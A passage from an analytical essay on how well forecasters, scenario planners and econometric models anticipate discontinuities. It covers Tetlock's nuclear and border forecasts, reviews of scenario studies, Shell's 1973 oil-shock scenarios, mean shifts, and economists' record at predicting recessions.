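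Experts did no better than non-experts on borders over 25 years. Both scored about 0.30, a little better than the 0.34 from using the true base rate.

Because the forecasters gave probabilities, we can count their false alarms as well as their successes. The table pools the three periods and treats any forecast above 50% as a warning. It leaves out forecasts of exactly 50%.

| | Forecasts about changes that happened: share with a warning | Warnings that were false alarms |
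|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, experts | 51 of 69 (74%) | 15 of 66 (23%) |
| Nuclear weapons, non-experts | 46 of 111 (41%) | 37 of 83 (45%) |
| Borders, experts | 56 of 152 (37%) | 18 of 74 (24%) |
| Borders, non-experts | 110 of 324 (34%) | 41 of 151 (27%) |

The nuclear experts warned of more of the changes than the non-experts did and raised fewer false alarms, so they were not merely more alarmist. Both groups mostly failed to warn of border changes.

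Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise because people understand the science of building a bomb much better than they understand why borders move. They quote a forecaster who wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was "5 to 10 years away". North Korea's test came nine years later. The forecaster's explanation was a short narrative, and its time range made it easy to check.

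The researchers call the study a proof of concept, and it has serious weaknesses:

- Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They included 4 and 11 nuclear experts, and 9 border experts in 1997.
- The forecasters spent roughly a minute on each country.
- They could answer only in steps of ten percentage points and had to round very small chances down to zero, so 65% of all the answers were zero.
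- Tetlock chose slow-moving subjects on which forecasters had a reasonable chance, and only countries that an informed person might already have worried about.

### Too few breaks to score

Sceptics reply that breaks are too rare for forecasters to demonstrate their skill, and a simple calculation supports them. Suppose one analyst gives each of ten independent pegs a 26% chance of breaking within ten years, another gives each a 10% chance, and the first is right. The second analyst will still get the better score if at most one peg breaks, which has about a 22% chance of happening. With a hundred pegs, the second analyst's chance of scoring better falls to about 2%, but few kinds of sudden change provide a hundred independent cases.

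The long-range study has far fewer events. Its nuclear results depend on three countries, two of which the researchers asked about in both years. Its nine border changes include three involving Ethiopia, two involving Russia and two involving Serbia, so they are not nine independent tests. Sceptics also say the experts did well because most of the nuclear questions were easy, since anyone who read newspapers could rule out Sweden or Brazil. Tetlock and colleagues reply that the experts kept their lead on harder cases alone, including a set that added Iran, Iraq, Syria and Libya to the three countries that did test nuclear weapons. That answers the objection about easy questions, but not the one about the small number of events.

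One event could have reversed the ranking of forecasters. In 1997, Tetlock also asked about the use of nuclear weapons in war. Experts on proliferation put the chance within ten years at 5%, and non-experts put it at 13%. No nuclear war happened, so the experts scored better. If one had broken out before 2007, the experts' average score for the 10- and 25-year forecasts would have been 1.70, worse than the non-experts' 1.46. Nobody knows whether the experts judged the risk well or were lucky.

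The scoring rule also matters. If a sudden change happens, a forecaster who gave it 1% gets a Brier score of 1.96 and one who gave it 0.1% gets 2.00, so the scores barely differ even though the probabilities differ tenfold. Tetlock and colleagues recommend logarithmic scoring for catastrophes. Under this rule, the penalty is $-\ln f$, where $f$ is the probability given to what happened, so the two forecasters would get 4.6 and 6.9. This properly penalizes overconfidence about rare disasters, but there are still few disasters to score.

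Almost none of the precision study's many forecasts are long-range, and the 25-year study's long-range forecasts cover almost no events. Together, the studies refute the claim that probabilities in world politics are always meaningless, and the nuclear results show that some people could foresee some lasting changes decades ahead. Neither study tests sudden changes that nobody had thought to ask about, which scenario planners most want to catch.

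Forecasters can partly get around the shortage of cases by forecasting many kinds of rare event, such as coups, defaults and epidemics, and checking whether about a quarter of the events they gave a 26% chance happened. This would test their general judgement, though it would be a much weaker test of their view of any one sudden change. Scenario writers face the same shortage and have no probabilities to pool across events.

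## Which discontinuities scenario studies included and which they missed

Scenarios can prepare people for a discontinuity only if they include it. *The Future Shocks* (van Notten, Sleegers and van Asselt, 2005) checked 22 scenario studies for discontinuities. According to the European Environment Agency's summary, eleven included one. Ten of these came from an intuitive process, which relies on group sessions and qualitative judgement. None of the studies based on models included a discontinuity.

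### Who writes breaks down

These figures seem to support the claim that stories capture breaks and models don't, but the size of the difference depends on how many of the 22 studies were intuitive. The summary doesn't give that number, so the table shows three possibilities.

| Intuitive studies among the 22 | Intuitive studies with a break | Other studies with a break |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 of 20 (50%) | 1 of 2 (50%) |
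| 17 | 10 of 17 (59%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 13 | 10 of 13 (77%) | 1 of 9 (11%) |

If nearly all the studies were intuitive, the method made no difference. If about half were, it made a large one.

The summary doesn't give the number of model-based studies either. If there were only two, and the eleven studies with breaks were distributed at random among the 22, the chance that neither model-based study had a break would be 11/22 × 10/21, or about 24%. The lack of breaks would then be weak evidence that model-based studies differ from the others. The chance falls to 11% with three model-based studies and to under 2% with five.

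Even a large difference wouldn't show that writing scenarios in words makes people think of breaks, because a study's purpose may explain both its method and whether it includes breaks. Seven of the eleven studies with breaks aimed to raise awareness, and the other four aimed to show their audience where it could influence the future. An organisation that wants to raise awareness among its managers will probably ask for dramatic stories, while one that needs a figure for electricity demand will probably ask for a model and a baseline.

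Whether a study counts as including a discontinuity also depends on the definition. The comparison used van Notten and colleagues' typology, which separates "trend" scenarios, whose paths are linear, from "peripheral" ones, whose paths are discontinuous. The typology takes this distinction partly from earlier writers who defined peripheral scenarios by their unlikely and extreme events. Two people using these definitions could classify the same study differently, because a discontinuity can be likely and an unlikely event can leave the trend unchanged.

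Van Notten and colleagues cite VISIONS, a European Commission project from 1998 to 2001, as an example of a peripheral study. About fifteen people wrote three scenarios for Europe over the next fifty years, using workshops with scientists, business people, officials, citizens and artists, and computer simulations to support the stories. The scenarios included severe disruptions to social trends. The project also described breaks it called bifurcations, including extreme climatic change and the failure of European integration. But the team presented them next to the scenarios, as teasers to stimulate the imagination, and critics found the choice somewhat arbitrary. A reader would learn that European integration could fail, which is the weakest of the three claims a forecaster can make about a break.

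The comparison of 22 studies counts the discontinuities that scenarios included, but not how many of them happened or how many others happened that no study had included. As an invented example, suppose the eleven studies with discontinuities contained thirty, of which six occurred, and that another eighteen occurred in the same fields but were in none of the studies. Then 20% of the discontinuities in the scenarios came true, and the studies anticipated 25% of those that occurred. Researchers could calculate the real percentages for many older studies. For example, the 18 that van Notten and colleagues examined in 2003 include scenarios of mobile phone commerce in 2005, the port of Rotterdam in 2010 and equality between men and women by 2015, and all of those dates have passed.

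Such a check might also show that some studies were right to leave out discontinuities, for example because none occurred in the five years their scenarios covered.

### National security

In 1999, a US national security commission headed by former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman published a review of 20 scenario studies. According to the European Environment Agency, the commission found that all of them tended to extrapolate current concerns and rarely explored how developments might combine to produce something startling.

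Five of the 20 studies followed Shell's method very closely and another six used variants of it. The method is supposed to stop people from just extending the trend, but the commission thought that the studies mostly did so anyway. This is a problem for the claim that planners can avoid extending the trend by replacing equations with stories.

The two reviews don't contradict each other. Van Notten, Sleegers and van Asselt asked whether a study included any discontinuity, whereas the commission judged what the studies concentrated on. If a study had three scenarios about familiar rivalries and a fourth in which an alliance collapses, the first review would count it as including a discontinuity, but the commission could still criticise it. The commission's verdict is also a judgement, since "tended to" and "rarely" are not counts.

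After comments from two reviewers, *Global Discontinuity* concedes that business and military scenarios perhaps give surprises more attention than the global environmental scenarios it criticizes. The commission's findings offer little support for that idea in American security studies, at least up to 1999.

In its main report, the commission warned of large terrorist attacks on the United States, two years before the attacks of 11 September 2001. The commission had just criticized extrapolation, and its own warning was a success. But it gave no numerical probability for such an attack, and it was looking at the first quarter of the century, so an attack in 2020 would have fit the warning equally well.

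### Breaks left out on purpose

Scenario writers also leave out discontinuities they know about. *Global Discontinuity* points out that the surprise and disaster scenarios the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change excluded from its emissions scenarios of 2000 were already in the published literature.

The panel's teams wrote storylines before they used models to quantify them, so they could have included a discontinuity in the storylines without needing equations for it. Van Notten and colleagues nevertheless use the resulting scenarios as their example of a trend study.

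The exclusion can be reasonable. Researchers mostly use climate scenarios as inputs to further modelling, according to the European Environment Agency. Someone estimating the warming from a given emissions path may have little use for a story about governments collapsing. A scenario that leaves out a shock can also be accurate over the long run. Global carbon dioxide emissions fell by about 5% in 2020 because of the pandemic but had recovered by the end of 2021, so a scenario without a pandemic could be wrong about 2020 and still forecast emissions over the century well.

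Excluding extreme cases does harm when readers forget they were excluded. Suppose a coastal city plans for the range between the highest and lowest scenarios. If the writers removed the extreme cases before they started, that range shows how much the future could vary if nothing surprising happens, which is too narrow for a city that wants to know how bad things could get.

Government pressure can't fully explain smooth scenarios. The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, a four-year international study of how changes in ecosystems affect people, was run by a non-governmental body and had more freedom than the climate panel, but *Global Discontinuity* lists it among the projects whose scenarios followed smooth paths from the present.

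*Global Discontinuity* makes one exception, for the Global Scenario Group, which began work in the 1990s. The group wrote "Conventional Worlds" scenarios, in which society keeps its present structure, "Barbarization" scenarios, in which society and the environment deteriorate badly, and "Great Transitions" scenarios, which lead to a flourishing civilization. The Tellus Institute, one of the institutes behind the paper, also helped to convene the group, so the paper's judgement isn't neutral. The group did include breaks, but as with the city council's four stories, one of the three types will look roughly right whatever happens.

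The COVID-19 pandemic prompted new scenario studies that featured a pandemic. *Global Discontinuity* says they came too late to help. They may help with the next pandemic, but they also follow the habit the Hart-Rudman commission had criticized, of building scenarios around current concerns.

### How two axes can remove a surprise

According to the European Environment Agency, Postma and Liebl (2005) argue that the standard scenario procedure itself filters out some discontinuities. They say it works well for developments that are already determined and for uncertainties that the group can name, but tends to exclude surprising or paradoxical developments because the group considers them inconsistent or logically impossible.

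The city council's scenarios for its industrial quarter show how this could happen. When the sub-group writes the scenario that combines high housing growth with strong government support, somebody suggests that the new streets are half empty. The others object that nobody builds thousands of flats where people don't want to live, so they remove the empty streets to keep the story coherent. But investors may buy flats to store their savings and leave them empty. New flats and empty streets seemed contradictory only because the group assumed that people buy flats to live in them.

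The axes also force a choice between two extremes when both may occur. "Housing growth" is either high or low, so the council has no scenario for a district where towers of expensive flats go up while cheap housing disappears.

Suppose the group found eight clusters of driving forces and gave each one two extreme outcomes, which makes $2^8 = 256$ combinations. The two axes fix the outcomes of two clusters, so each of the four boxes contains 64 combinations. The sub-group for each box writes a story about one of them, which it chooses mostly by asking which outcomes go together. The four stories leave out 252 combinations, which are likely to include a break caused by several unremarkable trends that nobody expected to coincide.

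However, any small set of scenarios leaves out most combinations, so a group has to reject some. Without a consistency check, the council could write a scenario in which the government pays for everything and cuts all its spending. The objection is therefore to how groups do the check. The European Environment Agency notes that claims of inconsistency can be highly subjective and may not hold up when a larger group discusses them.

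Postma and Liebl therefore suggest that planners build stories up from a range of trends instead of down from two driving forces, or work backwards from an unlikely event to its possible causes. Planners can also deliberately add an apparently paradoxical element, which makes the group state the assumption that rules it out. The council would then have had to state its assumption that people buy flats to live in them, and somebody might have disagreed. The European Environment Agency thinks that building up from trends deals better with surprises, but adds that planners often consider such methods too time-consuming.

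It is unclear how many scenario projects the objection applies to. The European Environment Agency writes that most practitioners use the two-axis approach, but a Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Scenario Planning*, found that it is neither the standard nor the dominant method. The thesis also found that practitioners work in surprisingly similar ways overall, though the details can differ vastly between experts and projects.

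Even planners who adopt the axes don't always use them as textbooks prescribe. Van 't Klooster and van Asselt (2006) attended more than 20 meetings of a project at the Netherlands Institute for Spatial Research. The team consulted outsiders in several rounds to find the two most important driving forces, but most of them rejected choosing only two. Some team members then treated the axes as scaffolding to remove once the workshops had produced stories. Others wanted to keep them, partly because readers would expect to see them. The team went ahead without agreeing and used the axes in different ways in its publications. A team that used its axes this loosely probably wouldn't reject a good story for falling outside them.

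### Futurists who meant to include change

*Accommodating or compromising change* suggests that changing the scenario procedure, including its axes, wouldn't be enough to stop planners from missing discontinuities. Its researchers followed professional futurists at work and saw them use knowledge about the past and present in two ways. "Historic determinism" treats the future as largely settled by the past and present, while "futuristic difference" allows it to be fundamentally unlike them. The futurists set out to use futuristic difference but gradually reverted to historic determinism.

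This is evidence from direct observation, rather than critics' general experience, that continuity bias affects people who write stories. These futurists wanted to include breaks, which makes the result more worrying than if they hadn't cared about them. But watching a few teams closely can't show how often teams fall back on continuity.

Van Notten similarly found in his thesis that scenario studies don't automatically consider discontinuity, so commissioning a study is not enough. He recommends a "culture of curiosity" about the future and its possible discontinuities. That sounds sensible but would be hard to test, since people could always blame a missed discontinuity on a lack of curiosity.

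### What 52 evaluations found

The broadest assessment of the method is the European Environment Agency's 2009 review of 52 articles, books and reports that evaluated scenarios or their use. It found "little compelling evidence" for the significant claims that people often make about the benefits of scenarios. It also found that scenarios had often failed to help organisations prepare for surprises.

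Robert Lempert of the RAND Corporation and three colleagues at its European branch carried out the study behind the review. They started with suggestions from practitioners and academics, then followed the citations, and did not claim to have found everything. Lempert had helped develop a computer-based method of generating scenarios that the review recommends, so he had some reason to be dissatisfied with the traditional method. But the main complaint in the review is that evidence is missing, and critics can answer it by producing that evidence.

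Hulme and Dessai (2008) distinguish three ways scenarios can succeed, and the evidence differs for each. A set of scenarios has predictive success if the future turns out as described, decision success if decisions based on it hold up well, and learning success if it involved people and taught them something.

The clearest results concern learning. Participants in one scenario project rated their skills in strategic conversation higher afterwards than before. This is only modest evidence of learning, since people may well feel they have improved after days of workshops, and it doesn't indicate whether they could foresee sudden change.

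The review found one study on decisions, which compared the performance of companies that used scenarios with that of companies that didn't. Phelps and colleagues (2001) looked at British water companies and computing consultancies. The European Environment Agency's main text reports that scenario use went with higher profits and returns on capital in both industries, but its bibliography describes the results for the water companies as mixed. Among the consultancies, according to the bibliography, scenario use went with better profits and returns on investment but had a weaker link with measures related to customers. Both accounts describe a correlation, which could arise because profitable companies can more easily afford planning exercises.

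The review found no study that had thoroughly tested, after the event, whether organisations that used scenarios ended up with strategies that coped better with a range of futures. Planners who reject forecasting should welcome such a test, because it wouldn't require anyone to have predicted anything.

A later review, *Scenario planning as organizational intervention*, examines studies by their processes, theories and empirical evidence, whereas earlier reviews had mainly sorted techniques. It also offers a framework to help others test the method. But in 2017, eight years after the agency's review, *Improving scenario methodology* still listed direct comparisons with forecasting among the contributions needed from researchers.

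## Shell and the 1973 oil shock

Scenario planning owes much of its reputation to Shell's anticipation of the 1973 oil crisis. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October that year. Within two weeks, Arab oil ministers had raised the price of oil without the oil companies' agreement, cut production and stopped sales to countries they regarded as enemies. The price soon quadrupled. In a book marking forty years of its scenarios, Shell claims that its decision makers were "mentally prepared for the worst because they had already imagined it". Retellings such as Polytechnique Insights' *How Shell anticipated the 1973 oil crisis* add that Pierre Wack, who led the work, never aimed to predict the future.

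Shell's planners included numbers and dates in their scenarios, so the case is not good evidence that scenarios without them forecast sudden change well.

### The prices and dates in Shell's scenarios

In the late 1960s, Shell's planning system projected past trends six years ahead, but some staff doubted that the trends could last. *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’* (Turnbull, 2022), a history based on Wack's papers and British government archives, reports that the Shell executive Ted Newland predicted the world would need another 110 million barrels of oil a day by 2000. He thought the industry was unlikely to supply that much without political trouble.

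Shell's planners first tried a probabilistic forecast, in January 1971. Michael Jefferson, who became Shell's chief economist three years later, describes it in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (Jefferson, 2022). The 1971 paper used subjective estimates and had a section on writing scenarios, but the planners apparently couldn't conceive of oil costing more than $2.75 a barrel by 1975.

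The table lists Shell's expectations from that paper to the eve of the shock, using Jefferson, Wack and *Appendix B*, a published summary of the scenarios. "Take" is what the producing country's government received per barrel, so it is lower than the price.

| Document | Amount per barrel | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| January 1971, probabilistic paper | Price of at most $2.75, then $3.50 | By 1975, then 1985 |
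| November 1971, "Low Take" scenario | Take of $2.35, then $3.25 | After 1976, then by 1985 |
| November 1971, "High Take" scenario | Take of $4.75 | 1979 |
| September 1972, "A" scenarios | Substantially higher prices | By the end of 1975 |
| January 1973, highest scenario | Price of $6.15 | Break before 1980 |

Wack's team timed the disruption in its "A" scenarios for 1975 because Wack expected oil companies and Gulf governments to renegotiate their 1971 Tehran agreement that year. The agreement set how much the governments would collect on each barrel. (Jefferson and *Appendix B* put the end of the agreement in 1976.)

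The team also had numerical reasons to expect trouble around then. It projected Iran's production, discoveries and reserves to 1985 and found that companies would discover more Iranian oil than they pumped for about five years, and less after that. Iran would then do better to raise prices than to keep expanding production. Saudi Arabia had plenty of oil but few ways to spend the money. The oil companies' plans implied that it would produce 20 million barrels a day by 1985, and much of the income would sit in banks, losing value to inflation.

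A government might prefer to leave oil in the ground if it expects the price to rise faster than savings would grow in a bank. Suppose oil sells for $2 a barrel, banks pay 5% interest and the government expects a price of $5 in ten years. If it sells a barrel now and saves the money, it will have about $3.26 after ten years ($2 × 1.05¹⁰), compared with $5 if it waits. If several governments reason this way, they will restrict supply and help bring about the higher price.

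The consuming countries' oil imports had grown by about one million barrels a day each year, then by about two million, and Shell's team expected much faster growth from the mid-1970s. The team quantified both its "A" scenarios and its more comfortable "B" scenarios by volume, price and the effect on individual producers and consumers. The "B" scenario that relied on finding enough new oil everywhere at once required 24 million barrels a day from Saudi Arabia, 13 million from Africa, and 6 million from Alaska and Canada.

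Shell's scenarios had numbers and dates, so the most cited success of scenario planning is poor evidence for methods without them. The January 1971 paper also had them but was further off than the scenarios that followed, so the case isn't clear evidence for numbers either. The later scenarios probably came closer because the planners had begun to ask what each producing government would want.

By Wack's account, the team came to see the disruption as inevitable in 1973 and stopped giving a date for it, and it didn't claim to know how large the price rise would be. He compared Shell to a canoeist who hears rapids around the bend. It isn't clear how much of this the planners wrote down before the embargo began in October 1973. Jefferson traces "the Rapids" to a scenario book of October 1974, which is also the source of the river drawing that Turnbull reproduces. But Turnbull writes that Wack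 presented the river image in September 1972, and *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history based on the scenario archive in Oxford, dates the start of work on the Rapids to 1971. Jefferson wasn't at Shell until 1974, but he cites the scenario books by page.

In May 1973, Shell's planners issued a report with a single scenario, in which the oil market threatened the prosperity of the industrial countries. They urged governments to act but accepted that they were making "an extreme assumption". This was much less confident than Wack's later claim that they knew it would happen.

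### How close the planners came

The scenarios had dates and prices, so we can check them. The break came about two years before the renegotiation, but the January 1973 book's looser claim that it would come before 1980 was right. Wack presented the "A" scenarios in September 1972, so managers who believed them had 13 months to prepare instead of the two or three years they expected.

Shell's warning to the British government was even further off on timing. In October 1971, David Barran, chairman of the Shell Transport and Trading Company, and Victor Rothschild, Shell's former research director, warned the prime minister, Edward Heath, of "a major world energy crisis between ten and twenty-five years from now", but the crisis came just two years later.

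The planners also underestimated the size of the shock. According to Madureira (2014), in Bösch and Graf's *The Energy Crises of the 1970s*, Shell expected the price to double to $5 by 1975 and reach $7 or $8 by 1985. A fourfold rise from the same starting price would be about $10, well above the $6.15 in Shell's highest scenario. Jefferson recalls giving Barran a better estimate, $10 to $12, before joining Shell. But he reports this half a century later, and the estimate was his own guess, made without the scenario team.

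Accounts differ on whether Shell foresaw the economic damage. Wack writes that his team simulated an oil shock before, during and after an ordinary downturn, and that this led Shell to prepare for a much more serious decline than it otherwise would have. Madureira finds that Shell's scenarios missed the recession and inflation that the price rise caused. Jefferson, who joined Shell a few months after the shock, thought the growth and inflation estimates circulating there were too optimistic.

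### Other people who expected a shock

Madureira asks what Western governments, companies and experts knew beforehand about three possible causes of the crisis:

- **Egypt's readiness to go to war and enlist the oil producers.** Almost nobody in the West saw this coming, because Egypt went to great lengths to hide it. It passed off its preparations as an exercise and had groups of soldiers fish along the Suez Canal just before the attack.
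- **The producers' interest in keeping oil in the ground.** The signs were public in Libya, which had ordered production cuts from 1970, and in Kuwait, which had frozen its output. Most Western analysts dismissed them.
- **The shortage of spare oil.** There was plenty of information about this, but many experts thought competition among producers would soon bring prices down.

Shell's planners foresaw the second and third causes but not the war. James Akins, who was in charge of fuels and energy at the US State Department, foresaw the same two causes and also missed the war, but he didn't write scenarios. He spoke fluent Arabic, knew people in Middle Eastern governments and studied the recent history of their dealings with the oil companies. In April 1973 he published his warning in *Foreign Affairs* as "The Oil Crisis: This Time the Wolf Is Here". According to Madureira, Akins expected the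 same prices as Shell, so he was wrong about the size of the rise in the same way.

Others also gave warnings. In December 1971, French government planners wrote that a major crisis was probable between 1975 and 1990. *Ghost in a Shell* reports that BP, Shell's rival, also predicted in a study that the producers' organisation, OPEC, would restrict supply. In May 1973, Heath's policy unit completed an internal government report with three scenarios, in which oil cost $3.75, $6 and $9 a barrel. The $9 scenario was closer to the actual price than anything in Shell's scenario books. But the report wasn't independent of Shell, since Rothschild headed the unit and several of its staff came from the company.

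Many well-placed people failed to foresee the rise in oil prices. The economist Morris Adelman, one of the most influential experts on oil, predicted a long decline, and Britain's Department of Trade and Industry was still expecting cheaper oil in 1973. Shell's planners deserve credit for doing better than most. But Akins reached much the same conclusion by a different method, which suggests that close knowledge of the producing countries mattered more than the scenario method.

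### What Shell did with the warning

Wack's team told the managers who explored for oil that they were about to lose most of their concessions, and told those who refined and sold it that their industry would grow slowly from then on. The team also advised Shell to let its national companies make more of their own decisions, because the shock would affect each country differently. Wack writes that Shell decentralised further and that this helped it adjust faster. He doesn't compare Shell's results with those of other oil companies.

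The investments most clearly traced to the scenarios were in coal and nuclear power. Jimmy Davidson, who ran Shell's planning department, later recalled that the work of Newland and his colleagues had "resulted directly" in them. In 1973, Shell bought half of a nuclear reactor business from Gulf Oil. Jefferson calls the purchase costly, and by 1981 Shell had concluded that the reactor could not be built at a profit and let Gulf buy back Shell's share. The scenarios may have led Shell to make a worse decision, even though their warning about oil was right.

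Outsiders disagree about how much influence Wack had. Turnbull reports that the historian Bretton Fosbrook doubts that the scenarios affected Shell's strategy and attributes much of Wack's fame to later self-promotion. Turnbull partly agrees but says Wack's papers show that his forecasts did influence the company. Those papers are not a neutral source, because Wack kept them himself. *Ghost in a Shell* points out that economic historians on the company's payroll wrote Shell's official history, so it isn't neutral either.

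Shell's influence on the British government is better documented, because Turnbull could check it in the government's archives. Shell's warnings reached the prime minister two years before the shock, and by May 1973 his policy unit was using similar scenarios. But other departments kept their more reassuring forecasts, and a report on saving energy was still in draft when the embargo began.

### Shell's later record

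Wack and Newland did much worse with the next oil shock, which followed the Iranian revolution of 1979. Jefferson says he had a hunch in March 1976 that the Shah of Iran would fall, but only one colleague on the scenario team supported him. A scenario book of June 1978 did mention a possible coup in Saudi Arabia or Iran. In Jefferson's view, Wack and Newland ignored the growing risks in the Middle East and then prepared too late for the fall in prices that followed. A profile of Wack called him "The Man Who Saw the Future", which Jefferson says "regrettably had proved not to be the case". Jefferson took part in this dispute and thinks he was right, which may bias his account.

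Jefferson also has a good claim to have foreseen the oil price collapse of 1986. In November 1979, Shell's European organisation, where he was then a planner, issued a scenario called "Hard Times" in which prices rose sharply, fell and then partly recovered. In 1981 he used it to talk Shell's refinery planners out of an expansion. Prices collapsed at the end of 1985 and began to recover in the third quarter of 1986. But he doesn't report any year or price that the scenario gave for the fall. Shell's central planners had also issued at least four other scenarios in April 1980, so the company had several scenarios to choose from afterwards.

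The scenario books also contained some clear misses. In January 1976, Shell's planners expected nuclear power to supply nearly 50% of electricity by 1990, but two years later they decided that a significant advance was infeasible. In their optimistic "Belle Époque" scenario of 1974, which Wack and Newland took seriously, the output of the non-communist world doubles between 1973 and 1985. The scenario, which appears in a conference paper published by the Boston Fed, required growth of about 5.9% a year, and actual growth was well below that.

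Hiar (2020) reports in *An oil giant predicted future warming — but missed the virus* that Shell's planners are also credited with foreseeing the fall of the Soviet Union, but doesn't quote the scenario or say when they wrote it. Without its wording, its date and the other scenarios in the set, nobody can tell whether the planners expected the collapse or only included some change in the Soviet Union as one of several possibilities.

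Critics told Hiar that Shell had missed the danger of a pandemic. COVID-19 cut demand for oil so sharply that by July 2020 the company had lost nearly half its market value. Shell's chief executive, Ben van Beurden, replied that "we had pandemic very clearly in our risk matrix", although its economic effects had been hard to assess. That entry shows only that Shell knew a pandemic could happen, as many other organisations did. A spokesman added that the scenarios were never meant as predictions. That is a fair defence, but it means that the scenarios Shell wrote before the 1973 oil shock were not predictions either.

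### Judging a method by its best-known case

People talk about Shell because its planners were broadly right. If the oil price had stayed low until 1985, Wack would have had little reason to write two articles about his scenarios for the *Harvard Business Review*, and few business schools would teach them. Some of the people who spread the story also sold the method. Wack, for example, helped Peter Schwartz found the Global Business Network, a scenario-planning consultancy.

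This kind of selection can remove nearly all the evidence from a success. Suppose that scenario planning either has real value, in which case a company that uses it has a 30% chance of foreseeing a major shock, or has none, in which case the chance is 10%. If we pick one company at random and find that it foresaw its shock, that success is three times as likely if the method works, which is useful evidence. But suppose instead that fifty companies use the method independently and we hear only about the most successful. The chance that at least one of them foresees its shock is then

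$$1 - 0.7^{50} > 99.9\%$$

if the method works, and

$$1 - 0.9^{50} \approx 99.5\%$$

if it doesn't. We would almost certainly have a famous success to talk about either way, so hearing of one tells us almost nothing about the method.

A fairer test would use the planning papers of every large oil company from 1970 to September 1973, whether or not they anticipated the shock. Researchers could compare the prices and dates in those papers with the actual ones to see whether companies that wrote scenarios came closer than those that relied on ordinary forecasts.

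## How quantitative models perform when trends break

A model fitted to American oil prices before 1973 would have predicted very little movement. Government agencies regulated the price, so it stayed the same for long periods. Then it rose from $4.31 a barrel in September 1973 to $10.11 in January 1974. *Forty Years of Oil Price Fluctuations* (Baumeister and Kilian, 2016) places a structural break in early 1974, because from then on the price moved with supply and demand, like other industrial commodity prices. Data from the regulated years could not show how large those movements would be.

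Economists now understand oil price movements much better, but mostly in hindsight. Baumeister and Kilian point out that prices are still hard to forecast because forecasters must also predict their causes, such as a boom in the world economy or a rush to store oil.

### When the average shifts

The econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry found that the breaks that damage forecasts most are shifts in the mean, the level to which a variable tends to return. A model that leaves out a relevant variable is less precise, but its errors roughly cancel out over time as long as the mean doesn't change. After the mean shifts, the errors all go in the same direction.

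Suppose that a country's growth rate, in percent, follows this equation:

$$y_t = 2 + 0.5(y_{t-1} - 2)$$

In a hypothetical country, economic growth tends towards 2%, and half of any gap between growth and 2% remains a year later. An economist has estimated the equation for this perfectly. Then the country's working population starts to shrink, and growth tends towards −1% instead. The economist doesn't know this and keeps using the old equation.

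The table compares her forecasts with those from two simpler methods, all for one year ahead. A no-change forecast repeats last year's growth. A "differenced" model adds half of last year's change in growth to last year's growth. It uses the same 0.5 as the equation but doesn't pull growth back toward a mean.

| Year after the shift | Actual growth | Fitted model | No-change forecast | Differenced model |
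|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | −0.25 | 1.25 | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| 3 | −0.63 | 0.88 | −0.25 | −0.63 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.69 | −0.63 | −0.81 |
| Eventually | −1.00 | 0.50 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

The fitted model's forecasts are 1.5 points too high every year. For example, after growth drops to 0.5%, the model predicts a recovery to 1.25%, but growth falls again. Hendry (2005) describes this pattern, in which forecasts tend to move in the opposite direction to the data. Timberlake, a seller of statistical software, calls charts of such forecasts "hedgehog graphs", because the forecasts stick out from the line of actual data like spines.

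None of the three methods predicted the shift. They all forecast 2% for the first year, and the simpler two did better afterwards only because they adapted.

Adaptable methods are less accurate in normal times because real growth rates include random shocks, and a method that follows the latest figure follows the shocks too. If the shocks have a variance of 1, the average squared error in normal times is 1 for the fitted model, 1.33 for the no-change forecast and 2 for the differenced model.

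Suppose that the mean shifts once in a century. Each year that the economist keeps using the old mean after the shift adds 1.5², or 2.25, to the fitted model's squared error. The no-change forecast has an extra squared error of 0.33 a year for the whole century, plus about 3 in total around the shift. So the fitted model is more accurate over the century unless the economist keeps the old mean for more than 16 years. Someone who chooses a method by its average accuracy could easily choose the one that does worst after a break.

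The pull towards the old mean also helps when a disturbance is temporary, which may be one reason recoveries are easier to forecast than recessions. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Predicting When the Economy Will Turn* reports that, across 26 industrialized countries, growth forecasts made at the start of the year were off on average by about 0.3 percentage points in recovery years and almost 2 points in recession years.

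### How many recessions economists saw coming

Recessions are sharp turns and common enough to count, though most are temporary disturbances rather than discontinuities. In *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, An, Jalles and Loungani (2018) studied growth forecasts for 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. They defined a recession as a calendar year in which a country's output fell, which happened in 153 of 1,306 cases, or 12%. They counted a recession as predicted if the consensus (the average private-sector forecast) was for output to fall.

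| Date of the forecast | Recessions predicted, of 153 | False alarms, in 1,153 other years | Share of warnings that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | 62% |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | 56% |
| April of the same year | 84 | 27 | 24% |
| October of the same year | 118 | 33 | 22% |

Forecasters rarely predicted recessions that didn't happen, but only because they rarely predicted recessions at all. The International Monetary Fund did about as well as the private forecasters, predicting 6 recessions in April of the year before and 17 in October. Before the Great Recession of 2008–09, the private consensus in April predicted none of the 70 recessions that came the next year.

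According to a tally reported by BNN Bloomberg (2019), the IMF was projecting fewer than a quarter of downturns by the spring of the year in which they occurred. An and colleagues found a higher share, just over half. The tally includes very small economies such as Nauru, which may partly explain the difference.

After a severe recession, forecasters predicted more recessions, but not very accurately. According to *There Will Be Growth in the Spring*, a column reposted on Naked Capitalism, they had predicted none of the 62 recessions of 2008–09 late in the year before each one. In September 2009 they predicted that eight countries would be in recession in 2010, and three of them were.

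These forecasts mix models with judgement, so they don't show how well equations would have done alone. An and colleagues suggest that economic models may be unable to produce big swings away from normal growth, and that forecasters who rely on them have the same problem. Forecasters also missed booms. Even in December of a boom year, their forecasts for that year were about 1.5 percentage points too low. An and colleagues see this as some evidence that forecasters erred because they lacked information, rather than because they feared the embarrassment of a false alarm. But they also think forecasters may be reluctant to revise their forecasts in response to news, good or bad.

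The test is also a little unfair, because a single growth figure can hide a warning. Suppose a forecaster expects growth of 3% in a normal year and −2% in a recession. If she thinks that the chance of a recession is $p$, her average forecast is

$$3(1-p) - 2p = 3 - 5p,$$

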